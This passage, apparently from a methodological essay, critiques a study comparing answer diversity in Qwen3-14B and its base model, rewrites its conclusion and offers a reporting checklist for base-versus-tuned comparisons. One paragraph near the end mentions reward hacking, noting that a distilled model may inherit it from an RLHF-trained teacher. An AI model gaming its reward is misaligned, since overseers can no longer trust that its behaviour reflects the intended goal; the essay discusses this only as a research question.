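The answers in the main comparison were apparently no longer than 40 tokens. Liu tested longer answers from the tuned model on 50 questions, and the average number of groups formed by its ten answers rose from 3.02 at 40 tokens to 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200. Since the maximum is ten groups, the gap from the base model at 200 tokens could be at most 1.7, compared with 5.68 in the main comparison. Liu notes that part of the increase in groups is mechanical, because the overlap measure tends to fall as answers get longer.

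Liu calls the tuned model "Qwen3-14B-Instruct", but Alibaba released no model under that name. OpenPipe's *Qwen3 14B Instruct* is a modified copy whose chat template makes the model answer without reasoning by default. Liu probably used Alibaba's own model, but naming the repository would have made clear which one it was.

#### The conclusion rewritten

A conclusion that fits the evidence could read:

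With answers of up to 40 tokens, Qwen3-14B averaged 3.58 groups of similarly worded answers per question, compared with 9.26 for Qwen3-14B-Base. Alibaba's post-training, which the company describes as distillation from larger Qwen3 models, probably caused most of this difference. The base model had already learned from synthetic instructions. The comparison cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of the teachers' own training, which included RLHF. The gap is much smaller for longer answers.

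This claim is about the training package as a whole. It includes the word "probably" because differences in prompt format, such as the use of a chat template, can account for part of a measured gap. Liu's practical warning about repeated answers still holds because it depends on how the tuned model behaves, not on how Alibaba trained it.

### When the effect of the whole package is enough

For many purposes, only the combined effect of post-training matters to people who use a language model, since most of them have no say in how its developer trains it. Someone choosing between Qwen3-14B and its base, for example, needs to know how the two differ on the task at hand. Users also don't need to know the training method to follow Liu's advice, which is to sample ten answers to each of their own questions and check how often all ten agree before relying on disagreement to detect errors.

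The objection fails when the question is about a different recipe or a model that does not exist yet. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, a guide to causal inference in medicine, illustrates the problem with "starting breastfeeding". Some mothers who start continue for at least three months, others stop sooner, and some also use other food. An effect estimated from one mixture of these cases may not carry over to a new setting. "RLHF" also covers many different treatments, and "post-training" covers even more.

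A forecaster might be asked whether a company that replaces RLHF with distillation will get models with more varied answers. If the forecaster mistakenly thought Qwen3-14B was trained with RLHF, they would count its narrow answers as a reason to expect an improvement. But Alibaba used distillation and the answers still narrowed, so the model is actually a reason to doubt that the switch would help.

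Forecasts about a method's safety have the same weakness. For example, tests on a distilled model cannot show whether reward hacking gets worse with more RLHF, because the student was never optimised against a reward model. It may have inherited reward-hacking behaviour from a teacher that was, but the severity of that behaviour would also depend on the distillation. A company that plans to use RLHF needs evidence from runs that varied the amount of RLHF and held the rest of the recipe fixed.

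### A reporting checklist

A report that compares a base model with its tuned version should include:

1. **Both models.** Give the repository, revision and numerical precision of each, and the date of the test if the model runs behind an API.
2. **Descent.** State the evidence that the tuned model came from this base, such as a technical report or a comparison of weights.
3. **The base model's data.** Say whether the developer reports instructions, answers or reasoning in pretraining, and quote unclear descriptions. On the card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, for example, Qwen describes a "pre-trained only model" but lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", as a user pointed out on Hugging Face.
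4. **The post-training stages.** List them in order for this exact model size, with the source and its grade. Reserve "RLHF" for the narrow sense and write "not disclosed" where that is the case.
5. **Teachers and rewards.** Name who or what wrote the example answers and what determined the reward, if the developer has said.
6. **Test conditions.** Give the prompts, chat template, reasoning mode, temperature, length limit and number of answers for both models.
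7. **Sensitivity.** Report the main result with its uncertainty, and repeat it with at least one other length limit or measure.
8. **The type of claim.** Say whether the conclusion concerns the checkpoint, the package, the method or methods in general. Use the same wording in the abstract and the title.
9. **Labelling errors.** If the study groups models by method, estimate $p$ and $q$, give the range of true differences they imply, and say whether anyone used the models' behaviour to assign the labels.
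10. **Other explanations.** Name the training methods and data that could have produced the same result, and the checkpoint or experiment that would distinguish between them.
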